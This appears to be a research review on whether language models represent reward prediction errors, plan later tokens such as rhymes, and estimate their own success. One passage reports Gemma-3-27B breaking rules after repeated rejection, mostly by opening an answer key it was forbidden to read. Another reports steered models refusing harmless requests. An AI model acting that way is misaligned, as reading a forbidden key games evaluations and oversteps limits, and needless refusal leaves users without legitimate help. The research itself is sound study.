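The conference version repeats most of the analyses on two models from other families, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The results for the grid and the graph were similar to Llama's. In the two-step game, both models performed worse than Llama, and the Q-learning model predicted their choices less accurately, yet their features correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's. This replicates the correlations but makes them less informative, since a model can apparently have such features and still learn poorly from reward. The reported replications don't include the removal tests, so the causal evidence still comes only from Llama.

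A later study of TD errors in language models concerns something different. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for changes in a model's chance of answering correctly as it reasons, not for rewards written in a prompt. Most of their models had gone through instruction tuning or RL, and they call their intervention results preliminary. (Work on a "value axis" in language models uses prompts closer to those of Demircan and colleagues.)

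It is also unclear how much of the Llama result comes from next-token prediction. Demircan and colleagues write that the model was only "trained to predict the next token", which is true of the base model but not of the instruction-tuned version. They call the model Llama 3 70B without saying which version they used. The bare name and plain-text prompts suggest the base version but don't confirm it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues specified a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence that pretraining alone can produce representations of a graph is firmer than the evidence that it can produce TD errors for reward.

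## Planning ahead in text

In the word-walk experiment, Llama seemed to represent which words were likely to come up later, although the task had no rewards. Looking ahead is more useful for predicting ordinary writing, because writers often choose early words to suit later ones. For example, a poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" has to lead up to it.

A model can represent what comes later without having a value function. For example, it may represent that a story is about to end in a shipwreck without rating that ending as better or worse than a rescue. But a network needs some information about what happens next to estimate how things will turn out, so it matters whether prediction teaches it to compute that information.

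### Two sources of future information

Researchers can often predict tokens several steps ahead from a language model's current activations. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current token happen to help with later ones too. For example, recognizing that a text is a recipe helps to predict both the next word and the tenth word after it. In "pre-caching", the network computes a feature now because it will help later, even if it is useless for the current token.

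Pre-caching might seem impossible when each term of the loss concerns a single token. But a transformer's attention layers read activations from earlier positions, so the loss at a later position also depends on what the network computed earlier. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, and θᵢ for the weights as used at position i. The full gradient is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the present prediction. The terms with j > i encourage pre-caching by changing the computation at position i to improve a later prediction. Wu and colleagues removed these later terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic network can still use its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to make them more useful later. The resulting increase in loss, the "myopia gap", measures how much pre-caching helps.

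The first experiment used an artificial task. At each position, a two-layer network received a random number x and usually had to output x, but occasionally had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. It is hard for such a small network to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. With ordinary training, the network learned to do this. Even when the sum was required only 1 percent of the time, so that each sine had a 90 percent chance of never being used, the network's scaled loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network.

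This shows that next-token training can produce pre-caching. The network stored an intermediate result that might be needed, but it wasn't forecasting anything, because the numbers were independent of one another.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch:

| Training | Loss per token |
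|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. In a second experiment with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. The true gaps could be larger, because those models started from ordinary pretrained weights and a short period of myopic training may not have removed all their pre-caching. Both experiments used sequences of only 64 tokens, which are too short to reveal preparation for text a page later.

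A probe that can predict a network's later tokens from its current activations is weak evidence that the network prepared for those tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five steps ahead from the activations of Gemma 2. The maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that served the present token.

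In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that the accuracy of such probes on ordinary text fell steadily with distance. By eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. The planning horizon seems to depend on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on text generated from a simple grammar mainly encoded the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths encoded much more about later steps.

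### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a good test of longer-range planning, because the first line restricts the last word of the second. A model could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end, or it could pick possible endings before it starts the line and write towards one of them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They trained a second network to imitate the model's computation using 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of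 the second line.

They then suppressed both features and added one for "green", found in another poem. This changed the predicted last word only when they did it at the newline. The "rabbit" feature also influenced the words in between. It promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like". Suppressing it made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time, as in a couplet about moonlight that ended on a meadow's "verdant green".

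This is strong evidence that the model can use a representation of a later word to choose earlier ones. The 70 percent figure measures how well the model writes towards a word researchers supply, not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, which may have contributed to the planning.

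With two candidate words active at once, the model might seem to be comparing options. But an ideal predictor of a human poet would have several endings in play too. Suppose the poet will end the line with "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4. After "His hunger was", the next word is "like" half the time if the ending will be "rabbit", and a tenth of the time if it will be "habit". The correct probability of "like" is then

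0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

and once "like" appears, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.88. These numbers describe a belief about the poet's plan, much like the belief about hidden subgoals in the grid experiment. They don't include a judgment that one ending makes a better poem.

### Smaller and base models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose preceding words that fit the later one. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

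The simplest test is whether a model chooses between "a" and "an" based on the noun that will follow. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. Inside the models, features for the planned noun were active before the article was written. Removing these features made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them fixed many of the mistakes. The models also had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number they had yet to work out. They are less likely to have made that choice by treating the words as a single unit, as they perhaps could with "an accountant".

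Most of these experiments used post-trained models, but Hanna and Ameisen also ran the two behavioral tests on base models. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters used "an" correctly more often than the post-trained ones did. So pretraining is enough for this kind of short-range planning, or at least for the behavior it explains. In the test of "is" and "are", only the post-trained models came to use "is" reliably, although the base models could do the arithmetic.

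The couplets gave a more mixed result. The larger models showed forward planning, since strengthening the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line led the models to produce that rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary rhymes. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of the new line and found that the remaining words made the new rhyme no more likely than the words of the original line did. The models mostly seemed to improvise. Features that detect the approaching end of a line became active, and attention then retrieved the rhyme from the line above.

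In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and post-trained versions. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted the average activation over lines with one rhyme from the average over lines with the other, and used the difference to steer the model at the end of the first line. In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

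They also tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, such as "trick" in "And stood for years, enduring every trick", then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often. Larger models scored higher, as did post-trained ones.

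Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so their disagreement probably comes from differences in their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the words before it. The test by Maar and colleagues avoids this problem, but its steering vector may encode a topic as well as a sound, because lines that rhyme with "night" may often be about darkness. A line about darkness tends to end in words like "light" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Steering towards two rhymes while holding the topic fixed would separate the effect of topic from that of planning.

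### Where models keep the rhyme

In the Claude experiment, researchers found the plan at the newline, and others have since looked for one there in other models. Ma and Rui used probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the rhyming word, about eight tokens away on average, much better than a probe at the next position did. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the newline with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on much smaller base models, replacing the newline's activations at every layer.

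| Models | Effect of changing the newline's activations |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | New rhyme in 63% of lines, at the best layer |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Almost none |
| Four base models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme is therefore decodable at the newline but not used there. Those models kept reading it from the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, the newline took over from that word around layer 30, and five attention heads did most of the copying. (The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval of 48 to 78 percent.)

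Size alone can't explain the pattern, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes strongly from the newline in both the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, so a model doesn't need post-training to carry a rhyme forward in this way.

Jacopin's attempt to inject a planned word shows how such an intervention can fail. Adding a word's feature at the newline made the model start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a word, and so could have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin says the result limits where the Claude finding applies but does not refute it.

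A transformer can plan a rhyme without storing it at the newline, because it can attend to the first line at any later point. To write towards an ending, though, it has to use the rhyme while choosing words in the middle of the second line. A model that uses the rhyme only at the last moment is improvising. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the output only at a few points late in the line.

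### The path-star graph

The strongest evidence against learning to plan from prediction comes from a simple puzzle. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave networks a path-star graph, which has several arms leading out from a central node, and asked for the path from the center to the end of one arm.

In one example, a graph has two arms, 4→7→1→9 and 4→2→8→5. The prompt lists the six links in random order, followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 5. The right answer is 4, 2, 8, 5. At node 4, the network has to choose between 7 and 2, and the right choice can't be determined from those two nodes alone. The network has to trace the path back from the goal, from 5 to 8 to 2, before it chooses.

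In next-token training, the network always sees the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. This is known as teacher forcing, and it makes the rest of the path easy:

| Correct path so far | Next token | What the network needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Trace the path back from the goal |
| 4, 2 | 8 | Look up the link that starts at 2 |
| 4, 2, 8 | 5 | Look up the link that starts at 8 |

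The lookup is a shortcut that works for every token except the hard one, the first choice of arm. Networks learn it quickly, and the tokens it predicts then have almost no loss and provide almost no gradient. Those tokens could have taught the network how to trace a path, since each is a step along the route back from the goal. The only remaining signal comes from the first choice, where guessing between two arms gives a loss of 0.69.

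That signal is hard to learn from because it does not reward partial progress. Suppose the network has to combine five operations to trace the path, with ten candidates for each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations is right. A network that gets four operations right and one wrong ends up at an arbitrary node, so it does no better than a network that gets all five wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps, under assumptions that make the task all-or-nothing in this way.

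Their experiments matched this account. They trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape with random labels. The networks eventually fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, as expected if they had learned only the lookup.

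As Blondel and colleagues argued, the hard part is reaching the lowest possible loss. Training doesn't find the solution here, even though the solution is simple and there is plenty of data.

### Fixes for the path-star failure

One change to the training supports this diagnosis. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the networks write the path backwards from the goal, every step became a lookup, and even small networks learned the task. This shows that the networks could learn each operation, but it does not show that they could carry out the whole chain before writing the first token.

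The other change was to hide the correct earlier tokens, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the prompt. Without the lookup shortcut, some networks solved the easier graphs, including the first step. They learned the tokens nearest the goal first and then worked back towards the start, so learning the later tokens helped them learn the earlier ones. On most graphs, though, the networks could not fit even the training data.

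Later work has found more reliable methods. Most of them keep the next-token loss and add a second one that requires information about later tokens:

- *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) trained a pretrained GPT-2 to predict tokens further ahead, and it solved several graphs on which ordinary training fails.
- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained a network to predict the order in which tokens would appear. On graphs with five arms of length five, it was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy. Predicting several tokens at once failed.
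- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state, and it solved nearly all graphs of every shape tested.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the next-token loss and instead changes the data, inserting a later part of the path into the training sequence as a subgoal.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the original failure on graphs of several sizes and found that the first step was hard to learn even when it was the only token to predict. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that transformers can represent a solution, but when that paper appeared, it was still unknown whether ordinary teacher forcing could ever find it.

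### When prediction teaches planning

The path-star graph is an extreme case, because a single token depends on the plan and a partial plan is useless. In most text, a partial plan usually helps. Suppose "an" is the right article 10 percent of the time. A model that always gives it a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 per article, and knowing the coming noun would remove all of it. A rough guess at the noun would remove some of it, so a network can improve gradually. Articles are also very common, which makes the skill worth learning.

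Planning a rhyme has a smaller benefit. In the earlier example, the correct probability of "like" was 0.34, and a model that ignored the ending and assigned it 0.2 would increase its average loss on that word by only about 0.05. At the end of the line, the model could still look back and find a rhyme, helped by the words a human poet had already chosen to fit. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan for this reason, and that RL on a model's own outputs may strengthen it, since the model then has to continue from its own bad openings. The small benefit may also explain why planning grows with size, since larger models have capacity to spare for it.

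Prediction should teach a model to plan when earlier tokens clearly reflect later content, partial knowledge of that content lowers the loss, and no simpler cue lowers it as much. Leela's puzzles may meet these conditions, since a sacrifice often makes sense only because of the move that follows it.

Next-token prediction trains a model to plan for what the writer was likely to do. A model trained on poems with clumsy rhymes should learn to plan clumsy rhymes, and it can't lower its training loss by steering a poem towards a better ending, because the training text is fixed. Researchers could look for a value estimate by taking two endings to which a model assigns equal probability, one of which makes a much better couplet, and checking whether its activations contain a signal that separates them and affects which one it writes towards.

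## Language models' estimates of their own success

The value of a partial answer to a mathematics question has a clear meaning because the final answer is either right or wrong. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value V(s) of a partial answer s is the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from s. Researchers can estimate this probability by having the model finish the same partial answer many times and calculating the fraction of final answers that are right.

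In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had language models give the probability that a proposed answer was correct, and trained an extra output, called a value head, to predict whether a model could answer a given question. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) cites this work as evidence that larger models are well calibrated overall. A well-calibrated model correctly answers about 70 percent of the questions on which it gives itself a 70 percent chance of success. More recent studies look for such an estimate in the activations of models not trained to produce one.

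### Before the answer begins

Xu and colleagues looked for a model's estimate of its own success at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They had models answer questions, recorded which answers were right, and trained a probe (a small two-layer network) on the activations. The probe was trained with TD errors, which pushed its score at each token to match its score at the next, and its last score to match the result. They expected such an estimate because of the soft-value identity, but that identity holds for every predictor, so it can't show what a particular network represents.

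Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs in stages, starting with those it weighted least. Its accuracy hardly changed even when it used fewer than 1 percent of the numbers in the activation vector. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to how much an animal values something.

The AUC measures the probe's accuracy. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over four models and two sets of questions.

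| Method of predicting success | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the full activations | 0.60 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer's first token | 0.48 |

Counting the words in a question gives most of the improvement over guessing and requires no access to the model. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, word count predicted success better than the value neurons did on both sets of questions. The probe may therefore be detecting ordinary features of hard questions, such as length and topic.

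The difficulty of a question for a particular model is a state value, since it determines the model's chance of success at the start of an attempt. But it doesn't measure how the attempt is going. Suppose a model solves half the questions in a test 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. A probe that detects only which half a question belongs to would have an AUC of 0.90, even though it would give the same score to every attempt at the same question.

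Knowing how difficult a question is remains useful in RL training. If a model usually solves a question 90 percent of the time, another success should change the model very little, while a failure is informative. RL methods therefore subtract the expected reward, called a baseline, from the actual reward. In this example, a success counts as +0.1 and a failure as −0.9. Some methods get the baseline from a critic, a second network that is often as large as the model and roughly doubles the resources needed for training. Others have the model answer each question many times and average the rewards, so they can cover fewer questions with the same resources.

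Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, get the baseline from the model's own activations instead. They fit a linear formula to the activations at the end of the question and the end of the reasoning, along with the average uncertainty of the tokens the model wrote. In tests of four models on mathematics, code, tool use and instruction following, the formula was competitive with a separate critic and often more accurate. The formula had some advantage because the critic didn't receive the activations from the reasoning or the uncertainty figures. Models trained by RL with the formula outperformed those trained with other RL methods.

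The formula takes the activations from one attempt as input and is trained to predict the average reward of the model's other attempts at the same question. It therefore estimates how hard the question is, not whether that attempt will succeed. Choi and colleagues chose this target because a baseline that depends on the response it is used to evaluate would bias the training. For the same reason, they use the activations from one attempt to set the baseline for another.

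This is strong evidence that a model's expected success on a question is linearly decodable. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers, since the training program reads the activations from outside the model. The experiment also can't show whether the information comes from pretraining, because the models had already gone through post-training.

### During an attempt

A state value should also rise and fall over the course of an answer. To test this, Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. The TD error is the change in the success rate from one paragraph to the next.

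They trained a second probe to predict these errors and again found that a few coordinates carried most of the information. They call these coordinates "dopamine neurons" because dopamine cells in the brain signal the difference between expected and actual rewards. In the examples they plot, one coordinate in layer 5 spikes when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

The relationship is much weaker across whole sets of answers. Among paragraphs where the success rate changed by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and measured TD errors was 0.28, averaged over the layers of one model. Including changes as small as 0.1 lowered the correlation to 0.15.

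The probe was still accurate enough to improve the models' answers. For each paragraph of an answer, a program generated four candidates and kept the one with the highest probe score. Three models averaged 72.3 percent on the MATH500 benchmark with this method, compared with 66.1 percent when the program chose at random and 67.3 percent when it used the model's own probability that a candidate was correct. All four candidates continue the same answer, so the probe's scores must reflect something about the quality of each paragraph, not just the difficulty of the question.

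In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a single direction that tracks whether a model is on course to succeed. They used transcripts of a guessing game, a form of in-context RL. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. The criterion stays the same throughout the game, so once the player works it out, every attempt succeeds.

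The direction belongs to Qwen3-8B, but Qwen did not play the games. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns in 300 games so that the researchers could choose when the player discovered the criterion. They then ran Qwen on the transcripts. For each game, they took the first paragraph after the discovery and subtracted the average activation before the criterion was met from the average activation afterwards:

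v = average over games of (mean h after − mean h before)

In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the dash meets the criterion, so Jiang and colleagues subtract the activations for the first five words from those for the last five. They call the result the value axis. To score new text, they take the cosine between the value axis and the activation at each token, which measures how closely their directions match, and average over the tokens.

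On games with 25 new criteria, the axis separated tokens before and after the criterion was met with an AUC above 0.95. An axis built the same way for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model reached about 0.8.

These figures show that the direction generalizes to new criteria, but not that it represents value. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position in a paragraph might also separate them. The player has also found the criterion and written it down before the dash appears, so its chance of success is already close to 1 and an accurate value estimate would barely change at the dash. The contrast seems to reflect whether the requirement has been met more than whether the attempt will succeed, much like the probability of "True" in the robot videos.

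Evidence from other tasks suggests that the axis measures something broader. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen solve 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. Using only tokens before its reply, the axis separated the problems on which Qwen was confident from the others with an AUROC above 0.75. Phrases like "Wait" or "Actually" suggest that the model is changing course. Solutions containing such a phrase scored lower on average than solutions of similar length without one, and the score fell sharply just before the phrase appeared.

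In both tests, the axis predicted what Qwen would say next, rather than whether its answer was right. Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing correctness with 225 programming problems, comparing the axis's score for a correct program with its score for an altered version. The scores differed most when they shuffled the program's lines (1.05 standard deviations), next most when they shortened the variable names to single letters (0.69), and less when they introduced real bugs or syntax errors.

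This order makes it harder to interpret the axis as an estimate of success. Shortening variable names does not stop a program from working, but a bug may, so an estimate of success should respond more to the bug. A measure of how orderly or familiar the code looks would produce the observed order, although it would also help somewhat to predict success.

### Changing the estimate

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Qwen uses the value axis by adding that direction to its activations as it worked. Steering towards high value made Qwen more likely to say that a partial solution would turn out correct and, when the question was reversed, less likely to say that it would turn out incorrect. Qwen also changed course less often on AIME problems and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects, including long programs full of rambling comments.

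We would expect these effects if the model used the axis to decide whether to continue with its current approach, but we would also expect most of them from a direction for confident writing. Someone who writes confidently doesn't often write "Wait" or explain every line, whether or not the work is going well. Both interpretations predict the same results here, because the experiments measured persistence mainly through the words that express it.

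Jiang and colleagues tested whether Qwen uses the value axis to compare options. They asked it to choose a word from a list and steered the activations for one of the words. Raising that word's value along the axis didn't make Qwen choose it more often, but steering along a different direction raised the rate from 37.7 to 44.1 percent. They had built this second direction by comparing paragraphs before and after the player first received approval. They conclude that the value axis reflects confidence in the response the model is writing, while the second direction reflects how good something is more generally.

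Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer of an RL-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B and measured its accuracy on MATH500, which was 75.2 percent without the change. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen either at random or by Wanda, a standard method for identifying the important parts of a network.

| Layer changed | Value neurons | Chosen by Wanda | Random |
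|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 48.2% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 67.0% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 65.8% | 74.6% |

The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but losing an estimate of its chances of success doesn't seem enough to leave it almost unable to do mathematics. Working out 17 × 24 doesn't require knowing how likely one is to get it right. An accuracy of 1.2 percent looks more like a general breakdown, which would mean the coordinates also do something else.

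Xu and colleagues measured factual recall to check whether removing the value neurons damaged the model generally. Zeroing those neurons in layer 2 changed accuracy on one set of factual questions from 42.6 to 46.2 percent and on another from 27.2 to 24.2 percent, far less than the change in mathematics. However, removing them from layer 2 damaged mathematics less than removing them from any other layer. Factual answers are also short, so slight damage has fewer chances to cause an error. If the damage added a 3 percent chance of failure to each step, only about 40 percent of otherwise correct 30-step solutions would remain correct, compared with 97 percent of one-step answers.

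The coordinates may also matter because their activations are unusually large. Language models have a few such coordinates, and removing them can disrupt a network regardless of what information they carry. Xu and colleagues tried four other ways of choosing unusual coordinates in layer 2. Removing the most damaging set lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes the explanation less likely, but they still list it as a possible confound. They also warn that a probe trained on different answers might select different coordinates.

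### Reward and punishment in a neutral maze

The studies so far began with text about success, such as approval in a game or right answers to questions. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) instead began with rewards that had as little meaning as possible. They used RL to train language models to move through mazes of emoji for office items, such as a ruler, a card index and a receipt. One emoji earned a reward, one brought a penalty, and the third marked ordinary path tiles. None has an obvious emotional association, and swapping their roles gave similar results.

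After training, Han and colleagues collected the models' activations for moves that led to each kind of tile. The reward vector is the average activation for moves to the rewarded tile minus the average for the other two kinds. They calculated the punishment vector the same way for the penalized tile. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the researchers treat them as the two ends of one axis.

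The axis affected much more than the models' behavior in mazes. Steering with the punishment vector made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, change course repeatedly and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The punishment vector also promoted words about failure and impossibility, and aligned with negative emotions. Han and colleagues describe the axis as "functional welfare", an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

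The same vectors had these effects in models that had never trained on the maze. In those models, the axis also separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. Training on the maze therefore can't have created the direction. It seems to have connected the maze's rewards to a direction the models already had. The effects also largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced RL, so the connection doesn't depend on a reward signal in the loss.

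A chat model that was never trained on the maze has still gone through instruction tuning and often RL, and either could have produced the axis. *How's it going?* (2026), the preprint of the same work, therefore also reports tests on models that had only been pretrained, and finds the axis there too. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining can produce a representation of how well things are going.

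The evidence still has several weaknesses. The vectors come from models trained on mazes, and the same calculation on a model without maze training gives vectors with little structure. That model also doesn't separate good moves from bad ones along the axis, which is reasonable because it has no information about the rewards. So the steering experiments show that later layers respond to the direction when an experimenter adds it. Later layers would also respond to a direction for "this text is about failure", which any base model needs to predict such text. The link to correct answers is better evidence that a model estimates its own success, because it involves activations that arise without steering.

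The opposition between the reward and punishment vectors can also look more meaningful than it is. If the average activations for the three kinds of tile were equally far apart and had nothing to do with good or bad, the two vectors would still have a cosine of −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. To address this, Han and colleagues subtracted the average for path tiles alone, which would give a cosine of +0.5 in the same example, and found that the vectors still opposed each other.

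Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, repeated the maze experiment on three models:

| Model | Cosine in late layers | Mastered the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 | Not stated |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.86 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | No |

The result for Qwen3-14B is about as strong as the −0.85 Africa gives for the original study. The cosine was +0.15 earlier in that model's training, so the opposition develops as the model learns the task. The result for Qwen3-4B is only slightly more negative than the −0.5 that three equally different averages would give, although steering with that model's vectors still changed its behavior outside the maze. Early layers gave strongly negative values in every model, which Africa attributes to the tiles being different emoji. The third model failed to learn the task, so the replication supports the original finding mainly for Qwen models.

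Ordinary failure also moves a model along the axis. Jhaveri and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B-Instruct answer everyday requests and rejected its answers four times in a row. Another model rated the frustration in Gemma's replies at 4.6 out of 10, compared with 0.3 in matched conversations without rejection. Gemma's activations also moved towards the negative end of a replicated welfare axis. After seven rejections in other tasks, Gemma broke rules more often, in 65 percent of cases compared with 49 percent, mostly by opening an answer key it was not allowed to read.

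When a probe for frustration gave a higher reading, Gemma was more likely to break a rule next, even after the researchers accounted for the number of rejections. But steering Gemma towards desperation didn't increase rule-breaking, and had about the same small effect as steering in a random direction. The steering was weak, so this result doesn't rule out that desperation contributes to rule-breaking. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude in their survey of related studies that naturally arising states have weaker effects than states induced by steering. Steering experiments may therefore overstate how much a model relies on these directions in normal use.

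### Confidence, sentiment and other people's prospects

Some of these findings could reflect something other than the model's estimate of its own success. The closest alternative is confidence, which can mean several things. If it means the probability that an answer is right, it is the same as a value estimate for a task that rewards right answers. It could also mean a high probability for the next token, but that probability did not predict success in Xu and colleagues' experiments (AUC 0.48), so their value neurons must contain other information. Finally, it could mean a confident writing style. Style could explain much of the evidence for the value axis, because the researchers tested that axis mostly against what the model wrote about its own work. It explains the welfare axis less well, because that axis separates right from wrong answers at the same level of confidence.

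Sentiment is a more serious alternative explanation for the welfare axis, because the ends of the axis closely match positive and negative emotions. In most text, success goes with cheerful language and failure with gloomy language, so a model could use the same direction for both sentiment and success. In one setting of the Gemma experiments, a distressed user described a crisis and nobody rejected the model's work. A probe for desperation rose more in this setting than in any setting with rejection, so it seems to respond to the emotional tone of a conversation as well as to failure. The welfare axis, by contrast, moved most when the researchers rejected ordinary answers, as we would expect from an estimate of success.

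Researchers could separate sentiment from success more cleanly by giving a model a cheerful solution that contains a fatal error and a gloomy one that is correct. An estimate of success would score the gloomy solution higher, whereas a sentiment direction would score it lower.

Even if a model does estimate success, the estimate might not be about the model itself, because a predictor has to track the prospects of characters in a text, and the assistant in a chat transcript is one of them. The value axis came from games in which Claude wrote the player's part, so Qwen was reading about a player's success, not its own. Jiang and colleagues do show that the axis later responds to Qwen's own work, but that work also appears in the transcript as the assistant's writing. These experiments therefore don't distinguish an estimate of Qwen's own success from an estimate of the success of whoever wrote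 the text.

A writer's chance of success can differ greatly from the model's own. Suppose a strong model continues the homework of a student who solves such problems 30 percent of the time, while the model could solve them 95 percent of the time. To predict the homework, the model should use the student's 30 percent, or less if the student has already made a mistake. Researchers could give the model the same partial solution twice, asking it once to continue as the student and once to solve the problem itself. If a probe for the chance of success read 30 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second, it would be tracking the writer that the model was imitating. If it read 95 percent in both, it would be tracking the model's own ability, which would be harder to explain by prediction alone.

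### What pretraining contributes

Learning to tell whether a piece of work is going well helps a base model predict what comes next on web pages, such as the marks after an exam answer, a forum post that points out a mistake, or a bug report that follows faulty code. In chess, the result tokens likewise helped predict what came next.

Suppose 10 percent of the solutions on a forum contain an error, and the next comment is a correction 40 percent of the time after an error and 1 percent after correct work. A model that can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones gives a correction a probability of 4.9 percent every time, for an average loss of 0.196. A model that detects every error has an average loss of 0.118. This reduction of 0.078 is a little larger than the 0.05 reduction from knowing the rhyme in the couplet example, and a model that detects only some errors would achieve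 part of it.

This predicts that base models will represent the quality of a writer's work, but not necessarily that they will change course when their own work goes badly. They imitate writers who persist with bad ideas as well as writers who correct themselves. The evidence broadly fits this prediction, although each study measures something different.

| Signal | In the base model | After post-training |
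|---|---|---|
| Value axis | No clear pattern across everyday prompts | High for narrow tasks, low for open-ended or political ones |
| Value neurons | About 44 percent of the top 1 percent are the same as after RL | Removing them greatly lowers accuracy |
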